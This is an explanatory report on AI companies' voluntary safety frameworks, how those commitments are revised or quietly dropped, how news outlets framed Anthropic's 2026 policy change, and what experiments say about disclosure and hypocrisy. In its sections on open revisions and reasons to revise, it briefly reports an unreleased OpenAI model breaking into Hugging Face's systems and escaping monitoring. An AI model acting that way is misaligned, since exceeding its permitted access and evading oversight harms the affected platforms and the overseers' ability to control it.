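# How press coverage of revised AI safety commitments affects whether companies keep, revise or quietly drop them

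## What AI safety commitments are and how companies change them

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test and protect their most capable models, and when they will hold a model back. Companies have made most of them voluntarily, starting in 2023, and have since rewritten many. News reports often present these rewrites as broken promises. It is unclear whether such coverage makes companies keep their commitments and explain their decisions, or makes them promise less in the first place. The answer depends partly on how companies change their commitments, because they can abandon one in several ways, some of which are far easier for reporters to see than others.

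### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

AI companies make their most detailed safety promises in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

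Most frameworks centre on if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will delay releasing or even developing it until certain protections are in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. The "if" is a model that could guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, and the model meets the condition if its help gives that person a substantial chance of success, for example above 10 percent. The "then" is that the company must offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists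 would be very unlikely to steal them. If the company cannot do both, it should not deploy or even store the model.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached the threshold that triggers a commitment. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because it would involve people building weapons. Companies mostly test their models on easier tasks instead, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well might be dangerous or might only be good at answering test questions. Much of the later argument over frameworks stems from this uncertainty.

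Promises also differ in how specific they are. An explicit pledge is a public promise specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the company kept it. For example, in its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) pledged to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower on its risk scale once safeguards were in place, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. A vague pledge is a public statement of aims that no observable act would clearly break.

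A framework can also contain an escape clause, which lets a company relax a commitment under stated conditions, such as a rival going ahead without safeguards. The clause is meant to address the worry that cautious companies will slow down while reckless ones carry on. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, allows such a clause but recommends that a company invoking it tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is doing so and that its work is no longer safe. That company would be following the wording of its policy while giving up the protection most readers thought the policy promised, so a headline saying it had broken its promise would be only partly accurate.

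### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments covered testing models by attacking them, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated images and audio, along with broader aims. Much of the wording was vague, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to write their own criteria for judging whether a company had done enough, because the commitments included none. The White House also didn't set up any way to monitor what the companies did.

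Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised on the policy and published its own general template a week later. The template asked companies to set limits on capability, name the protections they relied on, test for warning signs, and prepare to pause. It also asked for accountability, including some assurance that changes to the policy would not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

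OpenAI's framework followed in December 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below their own thresholds. Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks. Nine had set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

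### How a commitment changes

All of those twelve companies said in their frameworks that they might update them, but they made different promises about what they would tell the public when they did. The Seoul signatories agreed that if their approaches evolved they would "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". In the version of the RSP that METR reviewed, Anthropic promised to publish any new text before it took effect and to record the differences in a change log. Microsoft promised to publish its updates "where appropriate". Naver, the South Korean internet company, said only that it would keep updating its framework.

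In an open revision, a company announces a change to a commitment and explains it. On 18 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that the company had found that another model, the upcoming Astra, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyberattack capability. Revision is also routine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4.

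A quiet drop is the removal, weakening or lapse of a commitment without an announcement that names the change. A company can quietly drop one promise while openly revising the rest of its framework, if it announces the new version with a blog post and a summary that don't mention the deletion. Quiet drops are hard to count because the only known cases are the ones somebody found.

A company can also keep a commitment's wording but change how it interprets it, which is easy when the wording calls for judgment. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company deploy a highly capable model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI's leadership decides what is sufficient. Even a promise that looks plain can be open to interpretation. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to writing the rules for ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. It switched on ASL-3 safeguards for some models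 in May 2025, and in February 2026 it described its higher levels as still largely undefined. That looks like a breach, but one can argue about whether Anthropic had "reached" ASL-3 in the 2023 sense, because it explained that it applied safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold (Anthropic, 2026). It had also issued three new versions of the policy in between, any of which could have altered the promise.

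Missed deadlines are harder to dispute because the date is public. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of such policies, lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that have not published a framework. Four of them (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) were among the original sixteen signatories.

Plain non-compliance means that a company leaves its promise in place but does not keep it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let government testers examine models before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated the report. When a promise has no deadline, a company that has not kept it can usually reply that it still will.

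### Good and bad reasons to revise

Companies write safety frameworks before the models they cover exist, so the frameworks are guesses. OpenAI called its 2023 risk levels "speculative", and the Carnegie Endowment warned in its primer that many of the tests and protections then in favour could look ill-conceived in a year or two. A company that revises its policy as it learns would protect safety better than one that learns but leaves its policy unchanged.

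New evidence can also lead a company to tighten its rules, which the phrase "revised its safety policy" tends to hide. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. The company then required a new form of monitoring, which takes roughly 20 percent extra computing, during the training of its most capable models. A company may also change a rule because its threshold is too vague to tell when a model has crossed it, or because it requires protections that no single company can build. Anthropic gave both reasons for version 3.0 of the RSP.

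The bad reasons for changing a commitment are that a rival is ahead, a launch date is close, or the safeguard costs more than the company expected. The Carnegie primer said that nobody should expect voluntary commitments, in the long run, to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

It is hard to tell whether a company is correcting a flawed rule or loosening it to release a product, because both motives arise at the same time. A threshold doesn't constrain a company while its models are far below it. When a model gets close, the company learns for the first time whether the rule makes sense, but by then it also has a valuable product that the rule might block. OpenAI announced its rewrite in August 2026, when Astra was near the critical threshold, and two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed it. That timing fits a company loosening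 its rules to release a product, but it fits equally well with a company discovering that a document written mostly in 2023 no longer suited its systems. OpenAI's conduct that month is better evidence. According to Constantin, it paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold, which is expensive, and a company looking only for a way around its own rules would have had little reason to do that.

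### Three meanings of "transparency"

People on all sides call for transparency, but they use the word to mean at least three things. One is openness about policy changes, where the company announces that it has altered a commitment, shows what it altered and explains why. Another is openness about actual conduct and risk, including test results, incidents and which safeguards are really running. People also often call a company transparent because it has made many precise pledges. Strictly speaking, that describes how much the company has promised, though precise promises give outsiders something to check.

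A company can announce a revision openly and still make its pledges less precise. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite and presented it as bringing stronger requirements and clearer guidance. On one point, though, the new version was less precise. The 2023 rule had barred further development of any model that still scored "critical" after safeguards. The 2025 rule asks for safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's close reading, found that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a critical threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) shows a different mixture, because it turned some hard commitments into public goals but added regular risk reports.

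Companies made many pledges under the White House commitments but published little evidence of keeping them. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on public evidence, and the average was 52 percent. A company could lose points either by failing to do something or by doing it without publishing proof, and the researchers could not tell which from the outside. Guarding model weights is the clearest example, since a company may have reasonable security grounds for saying little about it.

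### Two rival predictions

If the press treats a company's change to a commitment as a breach of faith, one prediction is that the coverage will make the company and its competitors more careful about their commitments. Bad press can lose a company customers, staff and political goodwill. Managers who expect those losses will keep the promises they can, and when they can't, they will explain the change early and in full, because they would rather announce it themselves than have a reporter find it. This works only if journalists and readers are noticeably gentler with a change that a company explains than with one they discover.

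The other prediction is that harsh coverage leads companies to promise less and to change their commitments silently. When a company announces a revision to an explicit pledge, reporters can easily compare the old text with the new one and date the change. They have nothing to compare when a pledge is vague, and they can't report a deletion that nobody notices. If a company that explains its changes gets the same headline as one that hides them, managers will put fewer numbers and more escape clauses in the next framework, or they won't publish one, so that nobody can accuse them of weakening it.

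If critical coverage makes companies take their commitments more seriously, explicit pledges should survive a burst of bad press, and companies should give reasons for more of the changes they make. If it makes companies wary of committing themselves, pledges should become fewer and vaguer, and outsiders should keep finding unannounced changes. A mixed result is quite possible. For instance, a company might publish more about its risks each year while binding itself to less. Both predictions depend on companies responding to coverage. Competition, new laws or a surprising test result could produce any of these patterns without any press coverage, so a change that follows a critical story is weak evidence that the story caused it.

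## How news reports frame a revised commitment

When a company rewrites a safety framework, it usually changes many things at once, and a reporter with a headline and a few hundred words has to choose which to describe. Researchers who study the news call the result of that choice a frame. Many of them still use the definition Entman (1993) gave in *Framing*, that to frame is to pick out some aspects of a situation and make them more salient, meaning easier to notice and remember, to promote a particular view of it.

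Reporters can frame an event by defining a problem, naming its cause, passing moral judgment and recommending a remedy, though few reports do all four. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which reporters treated a foreign civil war as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side. A reporter who writes that an AI company has broken its word defines the problem as bad faith, and the natural remedy is to shame the company. If the reporter instead attributes the same event to unregulated competition, the natural remedy is a law.

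What a reporter leaves out can matter as much as what goes in. Entman drew this from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent chose the first. When the same two programmes were described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, only 22 percent chose it.

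Entman also argued that journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still leave one frame dominant. On his account, most readers won't form a competing interpretation from an isolated opposing fact, such as a company's rebuttal in the ninth paragraph.

### Whom readers blame

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic news reports, which focus on a particular case, such as one poor family, from thematic reports, which give background and treat the issue as a collective problem. In his experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment, as summarised by Springer and Harwood (2023), people who saw thematic coverage blamed failed programmes, the political climate or the economy. People who saw episodic coverage of poverty were more likely to blame the poor. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) concluded that television's reliance on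 episodic stories leads viewers to hold private actors rather than governments responsible for national problems.

Most stories about a revised safety policy are episodic, meaning that they cover one company's change to one document as a single day's news. If Iyengar's result carries over, these stories lead readers to blame mainly that company. A company that has weakened a promise therefore has a reason to prefer thematic coverage, in which rivals and slow governments share the blame. Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 revision was almost entirely thematic.

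Later studies make the result look less dependable. *Political news with a personal touch* (Boukes et al., 2015) found that human-interest television news made viewers blame the government more. *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (Boukes, 2022) linked a large content analysis of Dutch news about the economic crisis to a panel survey of 3,270 people. Exposure to episodic stories made people blame individual citizens less, the opposite of what one would expect from Iyengar. Effects on blame of politicians appeared mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

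Strong language can shift blame away from management. According to *Who's to blame when a business fails* (2011), financial reporters often describe a failing company as dying, and this metaphor increases overall blame but shifts it from executives to the economy, the government and consumers. A verb like "ditches" may not shift blame in this way, because it describes something the company does.

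The effects are also modest. Amsalem and Zoizner (2022), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and only small effects when participants met competing frames. The last condition most resembles real coverage of AI companies, since reporters usually quote the company's reasons. The participants were citizens judging political issues, so the findings apply less directly to the employees, large customers and regulators whose reactions an AI company worries about most. These groups know more about the subject than an average reader, so a headline should move them less.

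### What researchers have counted in AI news

Press coverage of AI is less hostile than the companies sometimes suggest. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, coded 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, all published in the year before generative AI took off. The tone was generally cautious, and the articles focused more on everyday uses and present effects than on speculation about the future. The tone was more positive in articles where only developers or vendors talked about their own tools. This suggests that how an article frames AI depends partly on which sources the reporter chooses.

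For *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers at the Constructive Institute hand-coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies for sentiment, main category and type of outlet. They rated 47 percent positive and 32 percent neutral. Most of the articles were about firms using AI, which is easier to cover favorably than firms building it.

Other researchers have looked for themes instead of tone. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* describes a computer-assisted study that sorted AI coverage into 24 broad frames and identified 1,631 articles centred on language models. The dominant frame worldwide treated AI as a matter of technology and business. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, based on a study of three newspapers, describes AI news as a running drama among governments, corporations, experts and citizens.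 A broken promise fits easily into that kind of story.

There appears to be no systematic count of how the press covers revised safety commitments. Such a count would need to include many revisions, some of which tightened the rules, and coders would have to record both the headline's wording and what the company changed. Entman warned against simply adding up positive and negative words, because a headline matters far more than a phrase near the end. This section instead closely examines reports on one well-covered case. These were the easiest reports to find, so the selection probably favours striking ones.

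### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The most detailed outside account is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, published by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

Anthropic removed language from its RSP that implied a promise to pause. It had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, so it would have had to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic also stopped committing itself to security strong enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing its model weights, and only recommends this for the industry as a whole. It removed nuclear and radiological risks from the list of dangers without explanation.

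The old promise was weaker than it sounded because a footnote contained an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened the clause. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent protections had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds, which is close to what ordinarily happens in a competitive market.

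Anthropic committed to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, controls on who can bypass those filters, and security measures. It also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, a Responsible Scaling Officer, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures.

Most of the additions concern disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic says it will "openly grade" itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The policy now also sets out the company's own plans alongside more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

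Anthropic kept a conditional promise to delay in an appendix. If it has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts from a lower level that it will raise if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

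### How reporters described it

Anthropic officials gave the story to Time as an exclusive, and the magazine posted *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) on the afternoon of the announcement. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Other outlets used similar verbs. The Wall Street Journal ran *Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments*, and the Canadian news channel CP24 republished a CNN report, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). The website Futurism published Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* under the label "Mask Off". The mildest headlines were PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy* and Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). None of these headlines used "revises" or "updates". "Narrows" may be the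 most exact verb, because Anthropic still promised to delay, but in fewer circumstances.

The noun after the verb matters at least as much as the verb. Time and Shapero correctly wrote of a pledge. But Gizmodo's headline, *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols*, suggests that the company had removed protections already in use, and Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that it was changing its policy "to lower safety guardrails". Williams and Freund found that Anthropic was not lowering any existing mitigation. It had given up promises about future ones. Critics can still object to that, but a reader of the Gizmodo and Engadget reports could reasonably conclude that Claude had become less safe to use that week.

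Reporters disagreed about the cause, and some linked the change to a dispute with the Pentagon. That same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to relax the company's limits on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. Engadget mentioned the pressure campaign in its headline, and Gizmodo's reporter found it hard not to connect the two. CNN's headline also set the decision in the context of the dispute, though its article acknowledged that a connection was not clear. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal there was no connection. The denial is plausible because the Pentagon dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the RSP deals with catastrophic risks from the models. The only evidence against it in these reports is the timing.

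The other explanation was competition, and here the coverage was closer to what Anthropic had said, though it sometimes paraphrased it too loosely. CNN reported, in a story carried by CP24, that Anthropic had said in its blog post that shortcomings in the old policy could hinder its ability to compete in a growing market. The post contains no such statement. In it, Anthropic cited the vague thresholds, the protections no single company could achieve alone, and a political climate that had turned against regulation. In the policy, it added that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That is also an argument about competition, but it concerns safety, and readers will judge a company more severely for fearing lost market share than for fearing reckless rivals. A sceptic could fairly reply that any company with a commercial motive would describe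 it this way.

The additions got less space than the deletion. CNN's report covered the Roadmap and the split between company plans and industry recommendations, but it did not name the Risk Reports or mention that existing safeguards would stay. It noted that Anthropic had not immediately replied to a request for comment. Another version, carried by the American television station KQ2, included a statement from Anthropic saying it had gone "a significant step further" by committing to regular, detailed public reports. Whether readers learned of the main addition seems to have depended partly on which version their local outlet ran.

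Semafor's summary, a few sentences long, mentioned neither the Roadmap nor the Risk Reports. It also made the old promise sound firmer than it was, saying Anthropic would stop training unless it could be "certain" that AI would be safe, when the old policy had asked for acceptable risk. Neither Semafor nor CNN mentioned the escape clause, so their readers could not know that the company had already left itself a way out. GigaLaw's short digest item, *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*, noted that the new policy depends on what competitors release, but it described pausing as something Anthropic used to do rather than something it had promised to do.

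This coverage offers few remedies, the last of Entman's four functions. Semafor came closest when it noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

### Two specialists who changed their minds

Williams and Freund write that their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause. They became more positive as they studied the policy. By their account, the company had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return, which they thought was the best option.

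Williams and Freund also accept that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have required expensive safeguards or a pause. A Risk Report at least lets the company call a risk high without stopping work immediately. It must also cover some models that the public can't use, and they know of no other frontier company that explains such decisions in a structured way.

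Williams and Freund still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, marks its own progress and decides what to redact, and that outside review of a Risk Report is required only under narrow conditions. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had met a goal on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards well before the January 2027 target. The evidence was its own comparison of its automated system with its bug bounty programmes. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their promises without adding any disclosure.

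One of their objections concerns press coverage. Under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have broken a well-known promise and drawn heavy public scrutiny. They expect much less reaction to a Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is unacceptably high and justifies going ahead anyway. If they are right, the new policy gives reporters more information but makes a decision to go ahead less newsworthy.

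Williams and Freund are only two people, so their change of mind is thin evidence about how readers in general respond to detail. They may have understood the policy better after a longer look, or they may have been swayed by spending a long time with the company's own arguments. But reporters who covered the story on the first day had to write at the stage when both were still negative.

### The case for the harsh headline

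The harsh headlines are defensible. They were accurate, because Anthropic did drop the pledge. Williams and Freund describe the change in the same words, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, written by specialists, calls it the "removal of a core safety commitment". Reporters also had good reason to focus on the promise to stop scaling, since in 2023 Anthropic itself had called it perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

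Anthropic had also benefited from people taking the promise at face value. According to Engadget, the pledge was a big part of the company's pitch to businesses and consumers. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West said the pledge was commonly understood to mean that if Anthropic's tools outran its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Because Anthropic let the public overlook the footnote for more than two years, it has weak grounds to complain when reporters miss it.

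Anthropic's announcement also understated the change. The company wrote about restructuring its policy and adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", and did not use the word "pause". Someone who read only the post might not have realised that the best-known promise was gone. Reporters made this clear, partly with Kaplan's help, and a gentler headline such as "Anthropic updates safety policy" would have hidden it.

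This defence justifies "drops" and "dials back" better than "rolls back safety protocols", and it doesn't justify leaving out the safeguards and Risk Reports. A headline can be accurate while the story under it misleads readers about what changed. If reports of a revision seldom mention the new disclosures that came with it, managers at the next company to revise a commitment will see little to gain in the press from offering any.

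### When "quietly" is accurate

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. WBUR's copy for the public radio segment *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) paraphrased this by saying that companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols".

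"Quietly" was wrong for Anthropic, at least. Five months earlier, the company had published its new policy, posted an explanation and given Time an interview, and newsrooms across North America had covered the result. OpenAI had also announced its 2025 rewrite. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the same index without using the word, and reported that the institute had long advocated aggressive action and that several of its reviewers shared its concerns. Axios reporter Ina Fried was WBUR's guest for the segment.

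When reporters write that a company "quietly" weakened a commitment, they accuse it of concealment as well as weakening, and most readers have no way to check whether the company hid the change. The word also makes it harder to tell an open revision from a quiet drop, and the hopeful prediction about press coverage depends on reporters distinguishing the two.

The word "quietly" is sometimes fair. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, wrote that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring specifically to the end of a requirement to test fine-tuned models (models trained further for a special purpose). OpenAI had left that change out of its own list of changes.

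Whether a company dropped a commitment quietly is harder to judge when it recorded the change in a change log. In 2025, the article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made that charge against Anthropic. In the change log of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic records that in March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That would cover its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. Anthropic also gives its reason there, which is that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. But few people read change logs, so a reporter could arguably call such a change quiet.

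### Gentler treatment for OpenAI, and for a pause

At least one major outlet gave OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite a milder headline. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote in Fortune that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The headline used OpenAI's own verb, "updated", and put the criticism after it.

The changes they described were about as large as Anthropic's. OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their power to persuade people and handle that danger through its terms of service instead. It would consider releasing models it judged "high risk" if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. It had also added an escape clause that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

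Goldman and Kahn reported that experts were split, and they quoted both sides at length. Some praised OpenAI for clearer risk categories and for publishing the framework at all, and Adler said he was "overall happy" to see the update despite his complaint. An unnamed safety researcher thought it reasonable to leave persuasion to the terms of service, since it is hard to test for in advance. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, found it useful that companies shared their thinking but was troubled that they might stop prioritising certain risks just as their models came close to posing them.

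Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". They left out that the 2023 rule counted a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model that scored higher without them. This omission made the loosening look larger than it was, even though the headline was mild.

Several things could explain the difference in tone. Anthropic had a reputation for caution to lose, and a promise to stop is easier to put in a headline than a scheme of risk categories. Anthropic also revised its policy during a week when it was already in the news, and different reporters wrote the stories. Comparing one Fortune article with a dozen reports about Anthropic can't separate these explanations.

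The tone of coverage changed again after Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. CNN's headline, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), presented the company's stated motive as fact. In February, CNN's headline had instead set the company's decision against the Pentagon dispute. Fortune's report, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), was more skeptical. It put the jump in the company's share price in the headline and noted mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies.

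## How audiences judge promises that are broken, revised or exposed

Harsh coverage gives companies a reason to explain changes to their commitments only if audiences judge a company that admits a change more leniently than one that gets caught. Researchers have tested similar ideas, mostly by having participants read short scenarios, called vignettes, and rate the person or company in them. The best-known experiments are about politicians, consumer brands and ordinary acquaintances, so applying them to AI companies takes some guesswork.

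### Telling the bad news first

In crisis communication research, "stealing thunder" means that an organisation releases damaging information before the media get hold of it. In a typical experiment, all participants read the same bad news, and the researchers vary whether the company or someone else discloses it.

Lewin and Warren (2024), in *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* (CSR is corporate social responsibility), tested a situation fairly close to that of a company whose public claims don't hold up. They asked 338 people at an American university to compare two scenarios about an invented company, Nova Inc. In one, Nova reported progress on community investment, its carbon footprint and human rights, while a news organisation reported that it was getting worse on all three. In the other, both reported the decline. Participants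 leaned towards the company that admitted its poor results, averaging 5.01 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation. Many said this version of Nova was honest or wasn't lying. Among those who preferred the other scenario, about half said that some sign of improvement was better than none.

The result probably overstates how much a company gains by admitting things. Participants saw the two scenarios side by side, which makes the honest company look better, whereas newspaper readers only see what one company did. In the dishonest scenario, Nova had also published claims that the news contradicted. A company that quietly drops a commitment often says nothing at all, and people may judge silence less harshly than a false claim.

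Disclosing bad news first also seems to help some companies more than others. In *Softening the Blow* (2014), companies with a good reputation did no better when they disclosed bad news themselves than when a third party did. For other companies, self-disclosure considerably reduced the damage. The effect worked through trust, so a company that people already trust may have little to gain by proving itself honest. If so, Anthropic, with its reputation for caution, had less to gain from announcing its 2026 revision than a less trusted company would have.

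Audiences also care about why a company is confessing. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company's message was meant to persuade them. Journalists often point out this intent, for example by describing an announcement as damage control or noting that the company chose which magazine to give it to. Such coverage may remove some of the benefit of making the announcement.

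### Catching a company in a contradiction

Lewin and Warren also tried to measure how much exposure hurts a company's image. They showed 300 Americans part of a sustainability report from Caterpillar, which makes construction equipment. Some of them then read a news article saying that Caterpillar had spent over $16 million on lobbying, mainly to block climate action. On a seven-point scale of hypocrisy, those who read the article gave the company 5.27 on average, and the rest gave it 3.03. The gap is large, but the comparison group read no bad news, so the gap combines people's dislike of the contradiction with their dislike of the lobbying itself.

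Another of their experiments separated the two better. It used Nova again but varied both the company's report and the news, so some participants read a report in which Nova disclosed worsening results. Among the 185 participants with usable answers, the average hypocrisy rating was 4.34 when the report and the news conflicted and 3.81 when they did not. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. The test is still imperfect because the researchers apparently also counted cases where Nova criticised itself and Forbes praised it as conflicts.

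These results suggest that disclosing only some changes can be risky. OpenAI's list of changes in April 2025 didn't mention that it had dropped the requirement to test fine-tuned models, and critics could compare that list with the new policy. Without the list, they could only have pointed to the missing requirement. Lewin and Warren didn't test a company that stays silent, so their experiments can't show whether silence would have harmed OpenAI more than the incomplete list.

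### Credit the company did not earn

People tend to dislike a hypocrite more than someone who does the same thing without having preached against it. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, a 2017 set of five studies by Jillian Jordan and colleagues at Yale, proposes that we dislike hypocrites because they deceive us about their character. By condemning bad behaviour, they imply that they behave well and so gain a good reputation they haven't earned.

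The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the experiments. In the first, 619 people read about situations such as a runner using performance-enhancing drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned the drug use, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do it". In the third, participants thought less of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of someone who illegally downloaded music and falsely denied it.

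Jordan and her colleagues then tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit to sometimes doing it themselves. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. But participants did not forgive hypocrites who instead admitted to an unrelated wrong of equal seriousness.

An AI company can resemble these hypocrites if it portrays itself as cautious and its rivals as reckless, then drops the rule on which it based the comparison. Announcing the change corrects the false impression, but perhaps too late. Unlike the honest hypocrites in the experiment, who never misled anyone, a company that revises a promise after two years has already gained customers and recruits from it. Readers may resent that even if the company is open about the change, especially if the promise was part of its sales pitch, as Anthropic's was. The company could reply that it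 meant the promise when it made it, and if so, it deserved the credit at the time.

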